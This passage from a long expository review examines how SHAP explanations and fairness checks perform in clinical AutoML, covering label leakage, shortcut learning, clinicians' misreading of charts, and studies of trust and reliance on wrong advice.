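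Software can also satisfy a fairness measure without helping anyone. For example, it can equalise false-positive rates by raising the rate in the group that was better off. Anderson and Visweswaran trained four kinds of model on three datasets, then retrained them with a limit on the equalised-odds gap, the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate between Black and non-Black people. For urinary infections in young children with fever, the gaps fell from 29–54 percentage points to 3–16. In the extreme case, the neural network's sensitivity fell from about 53% to 1%, and its gap narrowed because it missed almost every infection in both groups.

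The limit also changed the explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran ranked the features by average SHAP value before and after retraining, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Urinary infection (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Major bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
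| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings barely changed for logistic regression but changed considerably for the neural network on the two smaller sets of features. The effect could also differ by race. In the infection data, the neural network's correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for other children.

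The correlations are more informative than the study's significance tests. Anderson and Visweswaran say that two rankings "differ significantly" when they can't show that the rankings are correlated. With only seven features, even a correlation of 0.93 counted as a significant difference at their strictest level. They also compared each retrained model with a single original. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining can change a SHAP ranking even without a fairness limit, so the limit may not have caused all of the change.

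The bleeding results are the least reliable. Only 2.3% of those patients had a major bleed, but the published figures for logistic regression match a test set in which about half had one. Copied or artificial patients probably got into the test data, which might also explain why the other three models had near-perfect AUCs of 0.99 or 1.00.

Correcting a model for bias changes the model, and its SHAP explanation should change too, so a team that drew its SHAP charts before the correction has to draw them again. Some correction methods, including the one in this study, can also produce a model that makes some of its predictions at random. Weerts and colleagues consider this undesirable in many real applications, and in a hospital it could mean that two patients with identical records get different results.

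Researchers have mostly tested fairness-aware AutoML outside medicine. Weerts and colleagues list nine studies, seven of which used the same census data on income. Only one used health data, from a survey of medical spending.

### When a partial check is better than none

Supporters of built-in bias reports can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an imperfect check is better than none. Weerts and colleagues largely agree, saying that limited fairness measures will often be better than ignoring fairness, and that refusing to measure it would only continue current practice. In the earlier example of a model that missed more deaths among women than among men, a simple table would show the gap, and the team could investigate before any patient was harmed.

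A built-in bias analysis works only if the team treats its report as a reason to ask questions. Weerts and colleagues warn of "fairness-washing", in which a good score makes a model look fairer than it is, and of people's tendency to trust automated results too much. A single score makes both more likely because it hides the choices behind it.

FairLint-DL, for example, rates datasets out of 100 and gave the census data a 41. Part of the score is meant to measure how much a person's race, sex, age and country of origin affect the prediction. The tool averages the model's predictions over different values of those characteristics, then calculates how uncertain the average is. Under the paper's formula, a model that predicted a 50% chance for everyone, whatever their race or sex, would get the worst result. Any average prediction between about 1.3% and 98.7% would count as discriminatory. The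 finding that 96% of people faced discrimination may therefore largely reflect the model's uncertainty about their incomes.

A partial check can do harm if the team acts on a misleading result. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of those who qualified automatically for extra help. They qualified about 1.6 times as often as White patients, so a tool using the four-fifths rule would have warned of bias against White patients. A team that adjusted the algorithm in response would have taken help away from Black patients, who were already sicker than White patients with the same score.

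## Whether the reports help model builders find faults

Even critics of using explanations in patient care, such as Ghassemi and colleagues, accept that explanations can help the people who build and check models. But the builder in an AutoML project is often a doctor with no training in machine learning. Such a doctor knows which features make medical sense but may not know how to read a SHAP chart.

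### Features that give away the outcome

A model has a leak if one of its features contains information about the outcome that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. AutoML can make leaks worse, because software that ranks models by AUC will favour the ones that exploit a leak best.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, deliberately built leaky models to show how good they can look. They used data on 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die there, and the only features were diagnosis codes of the kind hospitals use for billing. All three models had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, higher than those of published models that used much more of the patient record. But the hospital finalised the codes only after each patient had left or died, so no doctor could have used these predictions.

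The feature rankings exposed the problem. The top feature was a code for a do-not-resuscitate order in XGBoost and a code for palliative care in the random forest. Brain death was among the strongest predictors in the logistic regression. Even a doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can see that staff often record these codes because a patient is already dying. Ramadan and colleagues used each model's own measure of importance instead of SHAP, but a SHAP chart would probably also have put the common codes near the top.

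The default SHAP chart might have left out rare codes, such as the one for brain death, because it ranks features by their average effect. Ranking them by their largest SHAP value for any patient would move such codes nearer the top.

A feature ranking also helps only if someone thinks about it. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUC of 0.87. Five of its six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure, so the model may just have identified people who already had the condition but no recorded diagnosis. The model's builders had published the ranking in an appendix, but their article discussed lower-ranked features.

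Some leaks look reassuring on a SHAP chart. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism screening models that predict an outcome determined by a questionnaire score, and whose features include the answers used to calculate that score. A doctor who saw those answers at the top of a SHAP chart would probably think the model was working well. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water-quality monitoring, had a similar leak, and its SHAP chart attributed 99.7% of total importance to the columns that defined the outcome and their copies. This revealed the leak because the researchers knew how the outcome had been calculated.

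### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

The best-known success for explanations in medical AI involves models reported to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) suspected that these models relied on shortcuts, patterns that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. (Su-In Lee also co-invented SHAP.) In some training data, all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the other images from a second, so a model could score well by recognising the source.

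The researchers trained neural networks in the same way as the published models, then tested them on unused images from the same data and on images from other hospitals (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Accuracy was high on the images from the same data but fell by half on those from other hospitals. The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and a second method that generates altered images. They found that the models often responded to text markers, the corners of the image or the patient's position, as well as, or instead of, the lungs.

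The external test showed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify the problem. A team that knows its model reads text markers can crop them out. Janizek also warned that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many images. A doctor who looks at one patient's explanation wouldn't have those other images to compare.

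### Hiding words that reveal a discharge plan

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to change what a model learns. Their model predicted from the notes of 1,956 spine surgery patients which ones would go home the day after surgery, and 438 did. Notes from the day of surgery often contain phrases such as "likely home tomorrow", so the model could predict correctly by repeating the doctor's plan.

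The researchers trained the model on the unaltered notes and calculated SHAP values for the words. They then masked every word that had a high SHAP value and also appeared on a list of discharge terms they had written beforehand. They retrained the model on the masked notes and tested both versions on unmasked notes from other patients.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
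| Next-day discharges the model found | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The masked version found fewer discharges, but its predicted risks were closer to what happened. Cho and colleagues consider this worthwhile, since the original AUC depended partly on words that revealed the outcome. However, they didn't compare the result with masking random words, so the improvement may not have come from SHAP's choice of words. Because of the list, they could only use SHAP to confirm suspicions they already had, and they could have masked the whole list without it.

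The masking may also have missed another leak. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For those who stayed longer, their stated rule removed only notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave several days of notes for a patient who stayed a week. Elsewhere, they say all the notes came from the day of surgery. If later notes did get in, the model could have identified a long stay from descriptions of the third day of recovery, and masking a list of discharge words wouldn't have prevented this. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls this kind of mismatch a common leak.

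### Data scientists who misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use these tools to find faults. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data, along with either SHAP charts or the charts of an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model described earlier. The researchers had planted several faults in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to the faults.

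| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages of some high earners replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to judge incomes today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

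Most participants noticed the last two problems, which they could work out without studying a chart closely. They did much worse on the four faults in the data itself. The replaced ages made predicted income jump at 38, and one participant wrote that the reason was unclear but the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". An AutoML tool can create the same fault when it fills in missing values with the column's average.

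The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 2% could accurately say what the scores on the global chart meant, and 48% did not understand them at all. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less likely to call it ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready.

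Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. This is a bad sign for AutoML users, who have less experience than anyone in the survey. Participants given the readable model's charts also read them more accurately than those given SHAP charts, which supports Rudin's position.

A later experiment gave a worse result. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar census data. Those with ready-made SHAP charts got 42% right and took 4.6 minutes, compared with 59% and 19.7 minutes for those without them. Interactive tools from Microsoft and Google did no better than static charts.

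The group without ready-made charts could make their own, and some did, so the experiment mainly compared people who received finished charts with people who had to investigate for themselves. Using AutoML differs from building a model by hand in the same way. The gap between the groups may be larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers wrote some of the wrong answers to tempt people who glanced at a chart.

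### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one category of training images, such as hand X-rays of young children. The resulting models relied on the added signal. For comparison, they trained normal models that ignored it.

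When an image contained the tag, the explanations of the faulty models highlighted it. The explanations were much less reliable for the blur, which has no clear outline. For images without the tag, they gave no clear sign that the model had learned to use it, so a person who doesn't suspect the tag might never check an image that has one. The explanations also often highlighted the tag when the model was ignoring it, so they could raise false alarms.

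The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about the possible shortcuts and had an explanation that measured the effect of a named concept, such as the tag.

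Later work is divided. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unsuspected shortcuts. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found more evidence of false alarms. They trained models to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on no images. Five explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in test images almost regardless of whether the model had learned to use it. A simple performance test did separate the models, since the AUC of models that had learned the shortcut fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

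False alarms of this kind should be less common with tabular data. A column has no sharp edges to attract attention, and interventional SHAP gives any feature the model doesn't use a value of zero. Doctors can still miss real faults, because a doctor who doesn't know that a column was filled in after the patient died has no reason to question its place on the chart.

### What the successful cases had in common

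In each of these cases, knowledge from outside the explanation gave people a reason to question the model. DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they drew any saliency maps, and Cho and colleagues wrote their list of words in advance. The critics of the blood pressure model knew what the drugs were for, and doctors knew that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia.

People without technical training can find a model's faults when the fault is familiar. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 818 people, most of them beginners or complete newcomers to machine learning, charts explaining a loan model that favoured men. Those who understood the charts better were more likely to see the model as biased. But the survey asked directly about discrimination and included a man and a woman who differed only in sex, which gave participants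 strong hints about what to look for.

Unlike the data scientists in these experiments, clinicians who use AutoML know how their own hospital treats patients and records data. None of these studies tested whether this knowledge makes up for clinicians' difficulty in reading charts. The AutoML papers described earlier are not encouraging, because several teams had a ranked list of features and still missed problems with timing or treatment.

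### Checking an odd feature

Suppose a doctor uses AutoML to predict deaths from data available six hours after admission, and "palliative care visit" appears at the top of the SHAP chart. The evidence suggests treating this as a question to investigate, in roughly this order:

1. Find out when the value enters the record. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the system stored it, because other timestamps can be earlier than the moment anyone knew the result. If staff usually enter it after the six-hour mark, it is a leak.
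2. Look at the column itself. Check how many values are missing, whether one value is suspiciously common, and how often patients with each value died.
3. Look for other columns with the same information, such as a do-not-resuscitate order. SHAP may have divided the credit among them, so add up their values.
4. Remove the whole group and run the AutoML search again. If only one column goes, the new model may use the others in its place.
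5. Test the new model on patients from a later period or another hospital, using only data that was available at six hours.

The fourth step measures how much the model depended on the suspect columns. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues removed mechanical ventilation from a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, because ventilation usually starts after admission to intensive care. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care fell from 49% to 17%. These drops alone don't prove a leak, because removing a good predictor also makes a model worse.

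An external test can also miss a leak. The COVID-19 models failed at other hospitals because their shortcuts were specific to the training data. But if another hospital also finalises its diagnosis codes after discharge, a model that relies on them could have an AUC of 0.97 there too. The team can catch this by running the model on current patients, using only the data available at that moment, without showing anyone the predictions.

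Before starting the AutoML run, it is safer to check when each column becomes available and to leave out any column whose timing nobody can establish. Waiting for something odd to appear isn't enough, since the questionnaire answers in the autism models would have looked sensible.

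## Whether explanations make clinicians trust a model more

Most clinicians will use finished tools that show a prediction, perhaps with a SHAP chart beside it. Medical papers often predict that the chart will increase clinicians' trust, and many clinicians expect this too. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, though only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. But people can be wrong about what would change their minds, so a better test is to show clinicians predictions with and without explanations and compare their responses.

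### Measuring trust and advice-taking

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. To measure reliance, they can ask for a clinician's estimate before and after showing the model's. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the model's estimate that the clinician moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

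Suppose a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, the model recommends 4, and the doctor changes the order to 3. The weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. A doctor who ignored the model would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. An average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway, or that half adopted the model's figure and the rest ignored it.

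The measure also doesn't depend on who was right, so a high score can reflect either appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

Clinicians' questionnaire responses can differ from their behaviour. According to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of intensive-care doctors found no correlation between how well they said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their decisions.

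### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) measured clinicians' trust in software and how much they followed its advice. The researchers recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They read short descriptions of patients, made a decision, saw the software's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three forms, in varying order: the result only, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical terms.

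| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

At these averages, a doctor who had planned to order 2 units and saw a recommendation of 4 would order 3.0 units with the result only, 3.2 with the result and SHAP, and 3.5 with the result, SHAP and the clinical explanation. The satisfaction scores are less informative because people who receive no explanation are unlikely to give high ratings for satisfaction with the explanation.

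The explanations had the largest effect on senior doctors. Among faculty, the average weight of advice was 0.34 when they saw only the result, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation, which brought them level with residents. In emergency departments, the corresponding averages were 0.43, 0.69 and 0.83.

Unlike the others, clinicians in surgical departments reported more trust in the software without clearly relying on it more. Their trust scores rose from 25.1 to 29.0 and then 30.9, about as much as everyone else's. Their weight of advice was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, but the differences weren't statistically significant. There were only about 20 of these clinicians, so the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

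The experiment is good evidence that explanations can make clinicians more willing to accept advice, but it isn't evidence that they made better decisions. None of the four measures depends on whether the advice was correct, and the study's abstract doesn't separate results for right and wrong advice.

The experiment also can't show whether the SHAP chart still helped once clinicians had the clinical explanation, because nobody saw that explanation without the chart. A medical reason for giving blood might persuade a doctor even if the model's recommendation depended on something else.

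### Why the wider evidence is mixed

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. The review screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and included ten. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no clear effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

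The five positive studies are weaker evidence than that count suggests. One found that physicians who considered an AI system's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, which doesn't show that adding an explanation would raise trust. Another asked pathology specialists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% said yes. Only one of the ten studies is listed as using SHAP. It reported more trust, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it didn't clearly state how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust.

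In one of the studies that found no effect, which had 223 participants, physicians looked at chest X-rays and received advice, with or without marks on the images showing the basis for it. Adding the marks had little or no effect on how much the physicians trusted the advice. The marks did improve the diagnoses of physicians who weren't radiologists, so an explanation can help people without increasing their trust.

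The two studies with varied results offer some reasons why an explanation might fail. Some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought.

Later research is also mixed, although reviews of medical imaging look more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 assessments of trust, of which 24 reported an increase, seven had mixed results and one found no significant effect. In the remaining assessment, trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image. But Nicolson and colleagues found no significant effect on trust among sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy.

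*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* is one of the studies that properly compare trust with and without explanations. Clinicians rated their trust in an AI system's diagnoses first without explanations and then with them, and the average increase was 17.5%. But the published scores make this figure hard to interpret. The average score works out at about 6.95 over both phases and was also about 6.95 with explanations, so it must have been nearly the same without them.

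The 17.5% may be an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which gives extra weight to increases from a low score. If trust rose from 2 to 4 for one image and fell from 8 to 6 for another, the average change would be +37.5%, even though the average score stayed at 5.

Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. The AI's reported confidence made no difference, with average trust scores of 6.95 for high-confidence diagnoses and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Ideally, clinicians would trust a diagnosis less when the reported confidence is low.

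Interviews also suggest that agreement builds trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found that feature attributions supported trust when they mirrored clinicians' own reasoning. If this is how attributions work, they will reassure a doctor least when the doctor disagrees with the model, which is when the doctor most needs help deciding which of them is right.

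Two studies found that explanations did not increase trust in predictions based on tables of patient data, the kind of prediction AutoML usually produces. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change healthcare professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. With explanations, they found the tool slightly more helpful when they were unsure what to do, but this increase was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

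The other study involved British general practitioners and QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Rago and colleagues report that in a first experiment, seeing QCancer's prediction changed how inclined doctors were to refer a patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. In a follow-up, the researchers added a simple chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The chart did not increase the doctors' trust in the predictions or their use of them, and the researchers speculated that doctors had found it hard to understand.

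### Charts and sentences

Rago and colleagues followed up on that suggestion by comparing SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 changes only one feature to its baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes. For the patient in the earlier example, replacing the high lactate with a normal value would lower the predicted risk from 60% to 20%, so lactate gets 40 points. Replacing the patient's age with the baseline age would lower the risk from 60% to 30%, so age gets 30 points.

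These numbers directly show what the model would predict if one value were at the baseline, which SHAP values often don't. But both numbers include the 20 points that appear only when lactate and age are high together, so they add up to 70 points even though the patient's risk is only 50 points above the baseline. In one of the study's examples, the model predicted a 31.9% risk of cancer, and the six numbers shown to participants added up to about 108 points.

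The researchers tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half saw the Occlusion-1 results as sentences, for example that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.8% compared with no difficulty swallowing. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table shows how much higher they rated Occlusion-1 than SHAP charts, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences.

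| Rating | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|
| Public: understanding | +0.04 | +0.80* |
| Public: trust | +0.39 | +0.46* |
| Students: understanding | +0.51 | +0.67* |
| Students: trust | +0.57* | +0.23 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The results for the public's understanding support this. Members of the public found a chart of the simpler numbers no easier to understand than a SHAP chart, but they rated the text with the same numbers about one point higher than the chart. The evidence for this is weaker among medical students, who understood the text and the chart of the simpler numbers about equally well. They also trusted that chart more than the SHAP chart, which suggests that content mattered to them.

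No participant saw SHAP values as text, because the researchers couldn't find a way to express them in sentences both accurately and clearly. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effects of format and content. The differences were also small, less than one point on a ten-point scale in every comparison with SHAP.

The most worrying result came from a test of participants' understanding. They had to choose the correct description of the percentages in each explanation from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A typical medical student had an estimated chance of about 24% of choosing correctly for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The students had rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 6.2 out of 10.

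Most participants could find the longest bar in the chart and so identify the most important feature, but they didn't know what the bar's length meant. The correct option for SHAP was hard to follow, since it described a "representative importance" based on "different configurations" of the other features. But every chart came with a written description, and a busy doctor is unlikely to study one more carefully than a paid participant. One of the clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

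### SHAP values in a language model's words

A language model can turn SHAP values into a short report. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*. Their system gives a language model the detector's prediction and confidence, and the features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's measured value and whether it raised or lowered the output. The language model is instructed to state the decision, list the main features in order, interpret them briefly and add a caution, and to use only the evidence supplied.

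In one example, the report attributes the decision to a very wide QRS duration and an inverted T-wave, two features of the heart's electrical signal, and calls them "strong indicators" of a particular kind of early heartbeat. SHAP can supply only the attribution. The language model added the medical interpretation, which is correct here, but it could write an equally convincing one for a feature that the predictive model uses for a bad reason. If a SHAP chart attributed a low risk of death to asthma, the language model might make up a biological explanation.

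Khalid and colleagues showed reports of this kind to 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust, ten found the explanation of an abnormal heartbeat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share reporting increased trust is 61.5% to 99.8%.

A bigger problem is that the cardiologists never rated the predictions without a report, or with an ordinary SHAP chart. They might have liked the system just as much without the language model. The two published examples are also easy cases, a textbook normal heartbeat and a clearly abnormal one, and the model was right about both. Khalid and colleagues claim in one place that the survey confirms their reports solve the black-box problem, but elsewhere they describe it, more accurately, as providing only formative feedback.

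### What small rating panels can show

In many papers on clinical models, a few clinicians look at the explanations and rate them. The ratings can show whether clinicians find a chart acceptable, and their comments can reveal problems with its design. If the same people rate several kinds of explanation, the ratings can also show which they prefer. But without a comparison condition, the ratings can't show that explanations increased trust, because clinicians may have liked the tool without them. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, between 57% and 74% of participants gave positive answers to questions about the model's output when it came with no explanation.

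*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* asked five clinicians at one institution to rate SHAP explanations on seven questions. The lowest average rating was 3.6 out of 5, for how easy the summary plot was to interpret, and the highest was 4.6, for how well the most important features matched clinical experience. Two clinicians said the plot needed more explanation, and one warned that colleagues might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. The study describes the ratings as "hypothetical willingness rather than evidence of clinical benefit".

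In the reported comments, no clinician mentions an apparent problem with the study's example waterfall plot. The patient had an HbA1c of 5.5% and took no oral diabetes drugs. Unless the patient was using insulin or another drug, this seems to meet the study's own definition of remission, an HbA1c below 6.5% without medication. Yet the model gave the patient only a 24% chance of being in remission, and the study interprets the HbA1c as a sign of persistently high blood sugar. A panel that rates the clarity and plausibility of explanations may never be asked whether the prediction makes sense.

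In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system for building and checking heart disease models, and test several kinds of explanation on ten clinicians. The clinicians gave SHAP's global charts an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for counterfactuals and 3.1 for LIME. They also saw SHAP waterfall plots, which explain a single prediction, but the results table has no rating for these. The published SHAP score therefore covers only charts that summarize many patients, which a doctor can't use to question one patient's prediction.

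One counterfactual, for example, was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would lower the patient's risk by 15%. Clinicians liked the counterfactuals because they could use them to tell patients what to change. But counterfactuals describe changes in the model's prediction, not the effects of treatment, so clinicians may have rated them highly partly because they misunderstood them.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians reviewed predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. For each patient, they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that imitated the complex model for similar patients, and the output of a Bayesian network, a separate model designed to be readable. SHAP was their favourite in 58% of reviews. They rated the Bayesian network lowest for both understanding and usefulness, so a model that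 experts call readable may not seem so to clinicians.

The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and had told the clinicians that some would be wrong. The clinicians still agreed with 86% of predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these patients seem to have been borderline cases. Each clinician also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have encouraged them to trust the rest. Every prediction came with explanations, so the study can't show whether the clinicians would have accepted fewer wrong predictions if they hadn't seen explanations.

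## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions

A SHAP chart that makes doctors follow a model more closely helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong. In the blood-ordering experiment described earlier, the charts led doctors to shift their orders further toward the model's advice, but the abstract doesn't report whether that advice was good. Researchers need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because average accuracy can rise even while doctors catch fewer of the model's errors.

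Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors who reject a wrong prediction always make the right decision themselves.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Right decisions | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

With the charts, doctors make slightly more right decisions overall, but they miss 15 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. At a hospital where the model was right about only 60 of 100 patients, doctors with the same habits would make 70 right decisions without the charts and 67 with them.

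Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer without looking for evidence against it. Supporters of explanations hope charts will reduce this bias without making doctors dismiss correct predictions.

### Early experiments with wrong advice

In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians short descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment. Some descriptions came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation, none of which was a SHAP chart. An expert panel's judgment determined whether a recommendation counted as right or wrong. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did with no recommendation. The explanation may not have caused the harm,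 since the wrong recommendation alone might have misled them.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared wrong advice with and without explanations. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, with help from a model that read chest X-rays. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which strongly predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have revealed the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis. Without any help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

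| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps recovered about 2 of those points. Even that gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

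Two other experiments used patient records, which are closer to the data in most AutoML projects. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs. The doctors changed their prescriptions in response to an AI suggestion, but adding a simple chart of feature importance did not increase the suggestion's influence.

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate 59 critically ill patients' chances of survival from their charts. The physicians used what they believed were two AI systems, one of which explained its advice. Both gave the same predetermined figures for each patient. The explanation was a graphic that ranked real and made-up factors by importance, using random numbers.

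The physicians followed both systems about equally, with a median weight of advice of 0.31 when a meaningless graphic served as the explanation and 0.35 without it. When the researchers later asked how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with the graphic and 4 to the one without, so the graphic apparently increased their trust, at least in retrospect.

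Neither experiment reported results separately for right and wrong advice, so the lack of a difference in weight of advice could mean that the explanations had no effect, or that they made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less. The second possibility seems unlikely in the Vienna study, because random numbers contain no information about which advice was good.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

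Nagendran, Festor and colleagues followed their 2023 prescribing study with a more realistic one, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated six simulated sepsis patients, represented by a mannequin with a monitor and a paper chart. The physicians prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation on a large screen, and could then change their doses. The recommendation was dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

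Four explanations appeared around each recommendation:

- the five most important features
- the predicted effect of the dose on the risk of death
- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the three past patients who had most influenced the model

None of the four was described as SHAP, although the list of features would have looked most like a SHAP chart.

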